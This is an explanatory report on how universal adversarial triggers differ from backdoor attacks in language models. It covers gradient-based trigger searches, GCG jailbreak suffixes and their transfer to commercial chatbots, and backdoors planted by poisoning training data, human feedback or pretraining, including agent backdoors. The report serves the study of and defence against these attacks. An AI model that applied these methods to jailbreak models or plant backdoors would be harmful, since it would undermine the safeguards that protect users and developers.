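# How universal adversarial attacks differ from backdoor attacks in language models

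## What are a universal adversarial attack and a backdoor attack?

Universal adversarial attacks and backdoor attacks both control a machine-learning model with a trigger, which is a text, or a feature of a text, whose presence in the input makes the model behave as an attacker wants. In a universal adversarial attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and searches for one trigger that works on most inputs. In a backdoor attack, the attacker changes the model, usually through its training, so that a trigger causes a chosen behaviour while the model handles other inputs normally. The two attacks look much alike to someone who sees only the inputs and outputs, because in both cases adding a short text to an ordinary input makes the output go wrong.

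Both ideas came to language models from computer vision. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found single, barely visible patterns that changed an image classifier's label for most photographs. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a street-sign classifier that worked normally except when a stop sign had a small sticker on it, which made the classifier label it as a speed limit.

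### Some vocabulary

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. The model's parameters, written together as θ, are the numbers (often billions of them) that determine what output it computes from those embeddings. A loss is a number that measures how far an output is from a desired one; for a classifier, the loss is small when the model gives the desired label a high probability. The gradient of the loss measures how the loss would change if each of the numbers it depends on changed slightly. Developers train a model by using the gradient with respect to θ to adjust θ and reduce the loss. An attacker can instead take the gradient with respect to the input's embeddings, and many searches for triggers start with this gradient.

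Training time is when a model's parameters are set. At test time, also called inference or deployment, the parameters stay fixed and the model processes new inputs. The boundary is less clear for large language models, because one organisation's finished model may be trained further by another. The first organisation pre-trains the model on a huge body of text, much of it from the web, and the second may fine-tune it, which means training it on a smaller dataset for a particular job. A backdoor attacker can therefore intervene at several stages.

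Researchers also sort attacks by what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access can inspect the model, including its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs, and "grey-box" covers everything in between. These terms have slightly different meanings in work on backdoors. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses "white-box" for an attacker who can insert a backdoor into a model directly and then upload the model for others to download. The paper's own attacker is grey-box, and knows neither the architecture nor the parameters but controls a small part of the training data (less than 3%).

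### A universal attack on a sentiment classifier

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) attacked a sentiment classifier, a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They looked for three words that would turn its positive verdicts negative when placed in front of any review. They excluded words that express sentiment, since a word like "amazing" could legitimately change the verdict. They found "zoning tapping fiennes", which reduced the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, even though nobody had trained it to respond to those words.

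Write f(x; θ) for the model's output on input x, t ⊕ x for the input with trigger t added, ỹ for the output the attacker wants, and L for the loss. In this notation, Wallace and colleagues' attacker solves

t̂ = argmin over t of the average over x of L( f(t ⊕ x; θ), ỹ )

The formula defines a search for the trigger that gives the lowest average loss over inputs of some kind, such as positive reviews. The parameters θ are held constant. The solution is a found trigger, which in this report means any trigger obtained by searching a model, whether or not anyone had tampered with the model beforehand.

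The average makes the attack universal. In an input-specific attack, the attacker instead looks for a change that flips the label of one particular review. Wencong You's *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Natural Language Processing* lists the usual changes, including typos, swapped characters and uncommon synonyms. The best change can differ from one input to the next, so an input-specific attacker has to solve a new search problem for every input, whereas a universal attacker solves one and then only has to paste the trigger into each new input. Wallace and colleagues point out that the trigger can then be shared and used by people with no access to the model's internals.

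An attack can be universal without working on every input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call a perturbation v universal if it changes the label of a randomly drawn image with probability at least 1 − δ, where the attacker picks δ. Across six image classifiers, under one of their two size limits, their perturbations changed the labels of 78% to 94% of images that were not used in the search. They also require the size of v to stay below a bound ξ so that people will not notice it. That condition has no good counterpart in text, because a word cannot be made too faint to notice. A text attacker instead limits the number of tokens, giving up some of the attack's strength for a shorter and less conspicuous trigger.

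### A backdoor in the same classifier

Now suppose an attacker can tamper with the sentiment classifier's training data before the developer trains it. The attacker picks a harmless phrase, say "on a wet Thursday", inserts it into a few hundred positive reviews, labels those reviews negative and slips them into the training data. Inserting or altering training examples in this way is called data poisoning, and it is the most common way to create a backdoor. Everything else in these reviews suggests a positive label, so the phrase, known as the trigger, is the only easy clue to the negative one, and the model comes to rely on it. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) gives this as the reason the basic attack works.

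The developer trains the classifier, checks it on ordinary reviews, sees nothing odd and releases it. Later, the attacker adds "on a wet Thursday" to a glowing review, and the classifier labels it negative. The phrase is called a planted trigger, and the classifier is called a backdoored model. A model trained without deliberate tampering is called a clean model.

Li and colleagues write the aim of a backdoor attack as the sum of two losses. In the notation used above, it is

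θ̂ = argmin over θ of [ Σ L( f(x; θ), y ) over clean examples + Σ L( f(t ⊕ x; θ), ỹ ) over poisoned examples ]

where y is the correct label. The sum over clean examples keeps the model good at its job, and the sum over poisoned examples ties the trigger to the attacker's output. That poisoned sum is nearly the same expression as the one in the universal attack. What has changed is the unknown. A universal attacker takes θ as given and solves for t. A backdoor attacker fixes t first, and training then solves for θ. An attacker who only poisons data does not even carry out the minimisation. The victim does, because ordinary training lowers the loss on whatever examples the dataset contains.

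Gu and colleagues define success by its results, with two conditions. The backdoored model has to reach the accuracy that its buyer demands on a private set of test examples, which the attacker has never seen. And on inputs that contain the trigger, it has to give a different output from the one that an honestly trained model would give. (These conditions are the ancestors of two standard measures: clean accuracy, which is accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger, and attack success rate, the share of eligible triggered inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result.)

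Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define a universal perturbation by comparing one model's outputs on an input with and without the perturbation. Gu and colleagues' second condition instead compares two models' outputs on the same input, and one of those models, the honestly trained counterpart, may never have existed. Whether a trigger was planted therefore depends on the model's history. An attacker could plant "zoning tapping fiennes" in another classifier, where the same three words would be a backdoor trigger.

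Gu and colleagues made a similar distinction. They described adversarial inputs, including universal perturbations, as "bugs in non-malicious models", whereas their own attack introduces the flaw. They also noted that a backdoor attacker has the advantage of choosing the trigger freely and can pick an inconspicuous one. A universal attacker is limited to what the search finds.

| | Universal adversarial attack | Backdoor attack |
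|---|---|---|
| At training time | The attacker does nothing | The attacker chooses a trigger, then poisons data or interferes with training or the parameters |
| Once the model is finished | The attacker searches for a trigger, then adds it to inputs | The attacker, or an unwitting user, adds the planted trigger to an input |
| What the attacker changes | Inputs only | The model, and later the inputs |
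| Access the attacker needs | Usually white-box access to the model or to a similar one during the search; afterwards, only a way to submit text | Influence over training data, the training process or the parameters; afterwards, only a way to get text into an input |
| What remains afterwards | An unchanged model and a trigger that anyone can reuse | A backdoored model, and perhaps poisoned examples in a dataset that others will use |

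Roughly, a universal attacker usually needs to read the model, while a backdoor attacker needs to change it. A universal attacker can sometimes find a trigger by searching one model and then use it on another model without reading that one.

### Why a trigger at test time does not tell them apart

Universal attacks happen at test time. Backdoor attacks begin in training, but they normally have a test-time step too, because a backdoor does nothing until someone puts the trigger into an input. That person need not be the attacker. Li and colleagues describe users who copy a prepared question into a question-answering system and get a malicious answer back. An investigator who finds a strange phrase that flips a model's output could therefore be looking at either kind of attack.

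Backdoor and universal adversarial attacks differ in kind because only the backdoor attacker changes the model. Whether the trigger works on many inputs also does little to separate them. Goldblum and colleagues say the key difference between backdoor and test-time attacks is that a backdoor trigger works on any input and in any model trained on the poisoned data. This is a fair contrast with input-specific attacks. But they concede that test-time attacks can in principle cover many inputs and transfer to other models, though less effectively, so the contrast with universal attacks is only one of degree.

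Backdoors differ from other forms of poisoning, many of which have no trigger. In untargeted poisoning, the attacker only wants to make the model worse. In an early case, the attacker fed a spam filter spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate email, and the filter began to block legitimate messages. Routine accuracy tests reveal this kind of damage, but attackers design backdoors to pass those tests. Li and colleagues call the preservation of normal function the "key difference" between poisoning and backdoor attacks.

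That holds for untargeted poisoning but not for targeted poisoning, where the attacker wants errors on a few particular inputs, such as one person's photograph. The model stays accurate on everything else, but there is no trigger that the attacker can attach to new inputs at will. A backdoored model must behave normally without the trigger and show the attacker's chosen behaviour wherever the trigger appears.

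### The NIST taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, intended to give the field a common language. The latest final edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2 E2025; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It covers predictive AI (such as classifiers) and generative AI (such as chatbots) separately, and its labels for universal adversarial attacks and backdoor attacks differ between the two parts.

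For predictive AI, an evasion attack happens at deployment, when the attacker modifies an input so that a finished model gets it wrong. "Universal evasion attacks" are a type of white-box evasion. A poisoning attack happens during training. Availability poisoning degrades the whole model, targeted poisoning changes the output on a few chosen samples, backdoor poisoning ties an output to a trigger, and model poisoning changes the parameters directly and can itself produce a backdoor. Evasion and backdoor poisoning are both integrity violations, in which the attacker forces the system to produce outputs that suit the attacker. Evasion requires the attacker to control test inputs, while backdoor attacks are, in the taxonomy's words, "the only attacks in the literature that require both training and testing data control".

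For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues classify "universal adversarial triggers" as direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the system's main user and types the hostile text. They classify backdoors as supply-chain attacks, carried out through data poisoning or model poisoning. The direct-prompting label fits a user who tries to get forbidden answers from a chatbot. It fits less well when a third party hides such a trigger in a web page for the model to read, which would be indirect prompt injection by the taxonomy's own definitions.

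The stages are clear throughout, but some of the terms overlap. The glossary defines a "functional attack" as one optimised for a whole set of data rather than a single data point. The term covers universal perturbations, but it is also used for backdoor triggers that spread across an image or vary with the input. A planted phrase can act as a "universal jailbreak", a jailbreak being an input that gets round the restrictions on a model's output. One example of targeted poisoning for generative models is a model that gives garbled answers whenever a query contains a certain word, which is a backdoor in the terms used here.

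On 9 November 2026, NIST released a further document, a draft also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), and it is taking comments until 18 December. The draft sets out a taxonomy that, according to NIST's announcement (2026), focuses on attacks on agentic systems, in which models act through software tools as well as answering questions.

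## How does an attacker find a universal trigger in an untampered model?

To find a universal trigger, an attacker has to solve the minimisation problem set out above by finding the short text that gives the lowest average loss while the parameters θ stay fixed. Testing every text would take too much computation. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021, a different team from the one behind *Hidden Backdoors*) uses film reviews with a vocabulary of 17,356 words. That allows about five trillion three-word triggers, and the attacker would have to try each one on many reviews. Wallace and colleagues avoided this by using the gradient to estimate which words are worth trying.

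### The search, step by step

The attacker needs white-box access to a model, some ordinary inputs and a wrong output to aim for. The search then goes like this:

1. The attacker decides how long the trigger will be, fills it with a placeholder such as "the the the", and puts it in front of every input in a batch.
2. The attacker runs the model on each input and computes the loss for the wrong output. The attacker then takes the gradient of that loss with respect to the embedding at each trigger position, and averages the gradients over the batch. The result is one average gradient, g, for each position.
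3. At each position, the attacker gives every word in the vocabulary a score, which estimates how much the average loss would change if that word replaced the current one.
4. The attacker tries out the words with the lowest scores in the model itself and keeps the ones that give the lowest loss.
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 from the improved trigger until the loss stops falling.

The score in step 3 comes from an earlier attack called HotFlip. For a candidate word w, it is

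score(w) = (e_w − e_old) · g

where e_w is the embedding of the candidate, e_old is the embedding of the current word, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. This is a first-order estimate: it treats the loss as if it changed in a straight line between the two embeddings. Scoring is cheap. The term e_old is the same for every candidate, so the attacker can leave it out without changing the ranking, and Li and colleagues note that a single matrix multiplication then scores the whole vocabulary.

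Step 4 takes more computation because each trial runs the model on the batch again. The attacker goes through the trigger from left to right using beam search, which keeps several promising partial triggers at once because a word that works well alone may combine badly with the words that follow. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) reran the search in *Universal Adversarial Triggers* with 100 candidates per position and a beam of five. One pass over a three-word trigger then takes at most 1,100 trials: 100 for the first word and 500 for each of the other two.

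### One swap worked by hand

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "the", "harbour" and "violin", and each embedding has two numbers. The trigger is one word long and is currently "the". The batch contains two positive reviews, A and B, and the attacker wants the classifier to label both negative. At the trigger position, the gradient is (−0.5, −0.1) for review A and (0.3, −0.3) for review B, so the average gradient is (−0.1, −0.2).

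| Word | Embedding | New minus old | Estimated change in loss, review A | Estimated change in loss, review B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| harbour | (3, 0) | (2, −1) | −0.9 | +0.9 | 0 |
| violin | (1, 3) | (0, 2) | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 |

For "violin", the score is 0 × (−0.1) + 2 × (−0.2) = −0.4. For "harbour", it is 2 × (−0.1) + (−1) × (−0.2) = 0. The attacker therefore tries "violin" first. The real change in loss may differ from the score because the gradient only gives the slope at "the", and "violin" is some distance away. If the average loss was 1.5, the estimated new loss is 1.1. If the attacker runs the model with "violin" and gets 1.2, the swap still helps, though slightly less than estimated.

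Going by the review A column alone, an attacker would pick "harbour", which lowers the loss by 0.9. But "harbour" raises the loss on review B by the same amount, so its average score is zero. "Violin" lowers the loss by less on review A, but it also lowers the loss on review B. Averaging makes the trigger universal because it favours words that lower the loss across inputs.

But an attacker can sometimes find a universal trigger without a batch of inputs. Li and colleagues replaced the batch with a single review, made ten slightly altered copies of its embeddings, and averaged the gradient over those copies. In most of their tests, the better of their two versions had more than half the success rate of the ordinary search. On one set of film reviews, 16 of the 21 trigger words it produced matched those from the ordinary search. So the trigger depends heavily on the model, and less on which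 inputs the attacker has.

### The results of 2019 and some later reruns

Wallace and colleagues tried the search on several tasks besides sentiment. One used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, where a model predicts whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. Adding a trigger cut accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.94% to 0.55%. Another task used SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. A SQuAD model answers by copying words from the passage, so the attacker has to include the desired answer in the trigger and add the trigger to the passage. One trigger made the model answer 72% of "why" questions with a phrase about killing Americans. Wallace and colleagues also found triggers that made GPT-2, an early text generator, produce racist text after unrelated openings.

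These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models were tiny by today's standards. In later reruns, success depended heavily on the model and the length of the trigger. Li and colleagues searched for three-word triggers without sentiment words. Their attacks succeeded on every test input against several simple classifiers, but on between 0% and 43% of inputs against classifiers built on BERT, a larger pre-trained model. Longer triggers work better. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) attacked DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. A five-token trigger cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%, and a ten-token trigger cut it to 0.4%.

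### Why the attacker cannot choose the wording

The attacker can partly control the wording by banning words from the search, as Wallace and colleagues did with words that express sentiment. But the ranking of the remaining words depends on the embeddings and the gradient, both of which depend on θ. In a clean model, "on a wet Thursday" probably has little effect, and searching won't change that.

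The words the search finds often reflect a quirk in the training data. Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, found that "nobody" changes model predictions from entailment to contradiction. In SNLI, 96% of the second sentences that contain "nobody" belong to contradiction pairs, so a model can learn to treat the word as a sign of contradiction, and an attacker can exploit this shortcut without having created it.

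Found triggers also tend to be nonsense, because the loss does not reward grammar. An attacker can add a reward for it. Arockiaraj and colleagues accepted only words that fitted common patterns, such as adverb, adjective, noun. They also penalised perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text. Their loss, which they maximised, was

classifier loss − 0.00005 × perplexity + 5

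The perplexity of their candidates ran up to about 100,000 and the classifier loss up to about 5, so the small weight puts the two on the same scale. (The constant 5 makes no difference to the ranking.)

The resulting triggers were more readable, and they reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 4%, compared with 8.6% for the unrestricted search of 2019. Accuracy on negative reviews fell from 89% to 12%, compared with 9.3% for the unrestricted search. A restricted search can beat an unrestricted one because neither is exhaustive, and the restriction can lead the attacker to a good trigger that the other search missed.

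These results are weaker evidence for fluent triggers than they appear, because Arockiaraj and colleagues allowed sentiment words. One of their triggers was "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and a human reader might also hesitate over a review that began like that. Putting "bad bad bad" in front of the positive reviews reduced accuracy to 38%, and drawing random words from the vocabulary and keeping the most damaging ones reduced it to 11%. So when sentiment words are allowed, a gradient-based search does little better than a random one at attacking positive reviews. The experiment shows that a trigger can be both fluent and universal, but not that it can also be innocuous, as a planted trigger can.

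### From classifiers to chatbots

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a universal jailbreak is a single text that stops the refusals. The best-known way to search for one is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The trigger is a suffix added after the user's request.

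A chatbot has no label to flip, so the attacker needs another target for the loss. Zou and colleagues chose the opening of the reply. For each request x they wrote an opening a that agrees to help and repeats the request, along the lines of "Sure, here is how to…". The loss for a suffix t is

L(x, t) = −log p(a | x ⊕ t) = −Σ log p(aᵢ | x ⊕ t, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to a text and aᵢ is the i-th token of the opening. The loss is low when the model is likely to begin by agreeing, and a model that has begun by agreeing tends to go on and answer. The opening repeats the request for a reason. If the attacker aimed only for the word "Sure", the search could end in a suffix that makes the model forget the request and cheerfully do something else.

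For a universal suffix, the attacker minimises the sum of these losses over many requests:

t̂ = argmin over t of Σ L(xⱼ, t)

This has the same form as the 2019 objective, since the same trigger minimizes both a sum and an average. GCG ranks replacement tokens with the same kind of first-order estimate, but differs mainly in how the attacker tests them. Wallace and colleagues worked through the trigger one position at a time. In GCG, the attacker lists promising tokens for every position, draws a random sample of single-token swaps from all the lists, measures the true loss for each, and keeps the best one. Zou and colleagues also found it better to add requests one at a time, each only after the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. To make a suffix that works on several models, the attacker adds up the losses from those models too.

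This seemingly small change in how swaps are tried had a large effect. AutoPrompt (2020) uses the same estimate but picks one position in advance at each step. Zou and colleagues ran GCG and AutoPrompt on 25 harmful requests, then tested the resulting suffixes on 100 new ones. On Vicuna-7B, a lightly protected open model, both methods succeeded on 98% of the new requests. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose developers had put more work into safety, GCG succeeded on 84% and AutoPrompt on 35%.

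As with the classifiers, an attacker can find a universal suffix without aiming for one. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made 1,200 suffixes for the small model Gemma2-2B, each designed for a single request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, used GCG to make one suffix for each of 50 requests. On Llama-2, the suffixes succeeded 34% of the time on the requests they were made for, but the best single suffix succeeded on 88% of the 50 requests. A perfect search could not give this result, because the suffix made for a request would always work at least as well on that request as any other. Huang and colleagues conclude that GCG usually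 stops far from the best solution, and that an attacker who runs it many times and keeps the best result benefits from chance differences between runs. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that a model has no universal trigger.

### Do found triggers work on other models?

Outsiders do not have white-box access to commercial chatbots, so to attack one they need a trigger that transfers, meaning it works on models other than the one they used to find it.

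Wallace and colleagues reported that triggers transferred between models on every task they tried, and later work on classifiers partly supports this. Verma and Agarwal found triggers on an older SNLI model and used them on a newer one, ELECTRA. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 26% on entailment pairs and from 87% to 26% on neutral pairs, but only from 91% to 84% on contradictions. They think accuracy fell less on contradictions because those pairs often contain words that give away the label, and the trigger cannot cancel the effect of these words. Li and colleagues found that triggers tend to transfer best between classifiers that use the same pre-trained embeddings, as expected, since the search ranks words by their embeddings.

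Zou and colleagues made suffixes on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco and tested them on commercial models available in 2023. Their highest success rates were 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 66.0% on PaLM-2, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. These figures count a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked. A single suffix made on both families of open models achieved 47.4%, 36.1%, 29.1% and 1.8% respectively. Without any suffix, GPT-4 complied with 8% of the requests. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models may have been more vulnerable because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. They also found that transfer got worse when the search ran too long, because the suffix overfitted to the models used in it.

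Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested transfer more widely, on 13 open models. (Their title uses "universal" to mean working across models.) They measured how much each suffix increased harmful replies, and the results depended on how developers had trained the target to refuse. Some developers use preference optimisation, which trains a model on judgements about which of two replies is better. Suffixes made with Zou and colleagues' combinations of models had no measurable effect on three such models, Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. Suffixes did not transfer reliably between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2 either. Other developers only fine-tune on examples of good replies, including refusals. Those models refused most harmful requests when asked directly, but suffixes quickly overcame their refusals, transferred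 to them more often, and kept working for new kinds of request.

Meade and colleagues had trouble attacking the preference-trained models. Suffixes made directly on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average, and two of the three suffixes had produced no harmful replies after 24 hours of searching. This is hard to reconcile with the 84% that Zou and colleagues reported for the smaller Llama-2 model. Scoring may explain part of the gap. Meade and colleagues used a separate model to judge whether replies were harmful, and they describe the earlier method, which looks for stock phrases in the reply, as brittle. They also reproduced some of the earlier results, including transfer to GPT-3.5. Their evidence supports their claim well that GCG does not reliably find transferable triggers, but they do not claim that such triggers don't exist.

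Research from 2025 and 2026 found similar results for plain GCG. Tan, Li and colleagues (*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, 2025) made a new suffix for each request and used GPT-4o to judge whether the attack succeeded. It succeeded on 62.6% of requests with a Qwen model of half a billion parameters, 39.9% with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and 4.0% with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. Counting every response without a stock refusal phrase as a success would have raised the Qwen figure to 93.3%. Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to model size, but the three models come from developers with different approaches to safety, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of training.

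*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) gives results for truly universal suffixes, each made on 25 requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average harmfulness score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.29 on those requests and 0.28 on new ones, so the suffixes were only moderately strong but worked almost as well on new requests. On two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the scores were below 0.05. The Qwen models gave compliant answers on unrelated topics, such as Marvel characters or fitness tips. Zou and colleagues had made the target opening repeat the request to prevent this failure.

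Attackers can do much better by changing the objective or the starting point. Huang and colleagues changed both. Their objective penalises a pattern of activity inside the model that accompanies refusals. For the starting point, they used a method called AutoDAN, which begins with a jailbreak prompt written by a person and improves it automatically, so that the text remains largely readable. They made all the triggers on Llama-3 and tried a single trigger on 50 new requests:

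| Method | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCG | 20% | 0% | 2% |
| GCG with the new objective | 86% | 30% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 14% | 56% |
| AutoDAN with the new objective | 90% | 52% | 76% |

Each change helps by itself, but on GPT-4o most of the gain comes from the human-written start. The combined method also succeeded on 48% to 90% of requests to models that reason at length before answering, including OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning model.

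Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, improved transfer in a simpler way. They argue that plain GCG wastes effort forcing an exact opening that the target model would never naturally write. Their version puts instructions for how to begin the reply in the prompt and computes the loss on only the reply's first few tokens. For triggers made on Llama-3-8B, average success on seven other models rose from 18.4% to 50.3%. Success varied widely between models, with 87.5% on Qwen2-7B but 13.5% on GPT-4 and 10.7% on Gemma-7B.

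So the poor transfer that Meade and colleagues found is partly a weakness of GCG, and defenders cannot count on triggers failing to transfer. The triggers that transfer best also involve more human writing than "zoning tapping fiennes" did, so the attacker regains a little of the control over wording that is lost in a pure search. The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so it is unclear how far any of this applies to the strongest chatbots of late 2026.

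## How does an attacker plant a trigger during training?

A backdoor attacker can use almost any phrase as a trigger, including one that no search of a clean model would find, but has to influence the model's training to plant it. The attacker wants training to minimise the loss from the first section, which is the loss on clean examples plus the loss on poisoned ones.

### Why the loss has two parts

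An attacker who only wanted wrong answers could leave out the loss on clean examples. A toy sentiment classifier can show what that loss adds. The classifier gives each word or phrase a weight and labels a review positive if the total of its weights is above zero. It trains on 100 positive reviews, each with a total of 4. The attacker has added "on a wet Thursday" to three of them and labelled those three negative. The phrase's weight, b, starts at 0. For a review with total s, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−s)) if the label is positive and ln(1 + e^s) if it is negative.

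| State of the classifier | Loss on 97 clean reviews | Loss on 3 poisoned reviews | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it learns from the poison (all totals 4) | 1.76 | 12.05 | 13.81 |
| Words of praise lose their weight until all totals are −4 | 389.76 | 0.05 | 389.81 |
| b falls to −8, and only the poisoned totals become −4 | 1.76 | 0.05 | 1.81 |

The second and third rows do equally well on the poisoned reviews alone. The second row is a classifier ruined by crude poisoning. The third is a classifier with a backdoor, and it does far better when the clean reviews are also counted.

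The clean reviews never mention a wet Thursday, so b does not affect their loss, and adding a million more would not pull b back towards zero. A real network has no separate parameter for each phrase, so clean examples can disturb what it has learned about the trigger. But the toy model gives a rough idea of why a few poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, and why later training on clean data may not remove it.

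### From choosing a trigger to using it

Li and colleagues carried out the whole attack on three tasks in *Hidden Backdoors*. They wanted triggers that human readers would overlook, and they tried two kinds. One replaces a few letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "е". The text looks the same to a person, but the model's tokenizer does not recognise the altered word and replaces it with a token that stands for "unknown". The other kind has no fixed wording. A language model writes a sentence that continues the original text, and the victim's model learns to react to the style of machine-written prose. (Some attackers instead use a search to pick the trigger before they poison anything, a hybrid that a later section takes up.)

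The attacker next builds the poisoned examples. To poison a classifier that detects toxic comments, Li and colleagues inserted the trigger into toxic comments and changed their labels to "non-toxic". They mixed these examples into the clean training set and fine-tuned BERT on the result, as a victim normally would. To use the backdoor, an attacker would post a toxic comment with the same letters swapped, and the filter would let it through.

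With 3% of the training data poisoned, both kinds of trigger succeeded at least 97% of the time. With lookalike letters, poisoning only 87 comments, or 0.3% of the data, gave an attack success rate of 97.9%. The poisoned classifier scored 95.3 out of 100 on ordinary comments, against 94.8 for a clean model, so a developer checking its performance would have noticed nothing. In English-to-French translation, poisoning 0.05% of the sentence pairs made the model insert a false notice about an election almost every time it saw the trigger.

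In question answering, Li and colleagues added 27 poisoned samples to a training set of 92,024 and reached an attack success rate of about 91%. Besides altering the question, the attacker had to put the desired answer ("An apple a day keeps the doctor away") into the passage, as in Wallace and colleagues' attack on the same kind of model.

The trigger's position can also matter. When Li and colleagues trained the translation model with the altered letters at the front of a sentence, the trigger worked 99.8% of the time there but 5.7% of the time at the end. In question answering, though, a trigger planted in one position also worked in others.

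The toxic-comment attack also requires control over labels. Li and colleagues imagine an attacker who leaves poisoned text on websites for developers to collect. This scenario is more realistic for translation, where a web page can supply both the sentence and its false translation, than for toxic comments, which the developer or a hired annotator would normally label after collection. They might well label an abusive comment correctly.

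### Poisoned human feedback

An annotator can be the attacker. Many developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators compare two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer first trains a reward model r, which scores replies, by minimising

−log σ( r(x, preferred reply) − r(x, rejected reply) )

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that score highly.

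*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes an attack in which a malicious annotator writes harmful requests, adds a secret trigger to each, and marks the more harmful reply as the better one. This swaps the two replies in the formula, but only for prompts with the trigger. The reward model learns to reward harmful replies when the trigger is present, and in the second stage of training the chatbot learns to give them.

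The trigger is a universal jailbreak because it works on harmful requests in general, not just the ones the annotator wrote. It would look much like a GCG suffix to a user, but it has no effect on an unpoisoned model.

Rando and Tramèr had to poison at least 5% of the data for the backdoor to get through both stages in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which is a lot for one annotator on a large project. A likely reason is that the annotator influences the chatbot only indirectly, through the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a newer method, trains the chatbot on the comparisons themselves, without a reward model. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) found that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to plant a backdoor with DPO, compared with the 3–4% it cites for RLHF.

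### How many documents does an attacker need?

An attacker who had to poison even 0.1% of a modern pre-training set would need an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionately more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger.

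The researchers measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack did not succeed with 100 documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

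The same pattern appeared with other behaviours. Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model, Pythia-6.9B, with examples that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen rather than on their share of the data. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data. The toy classifier behaves similarly because reviews without the phrase do not change the phrase's weight.

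A near-constant number of poisoned examples is a problem for developers because anyone can publish 250 web pages. But 250 may not be enough in other settings, since gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. Packing many poisoned examples into the same training step also raised the number required, perhaps because a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the association. The largest model tested was small by 2026 standards, so the result gives reason to doubt that size protects a model, but it was not measured on current models.

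Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, which makes an agent issue the attacker's command when the trigger is present. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on data that was 0.1% poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that works in a computer's command line. Attack success rose with model size, reaching about 92% for the largest model, and was still above zero at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%.

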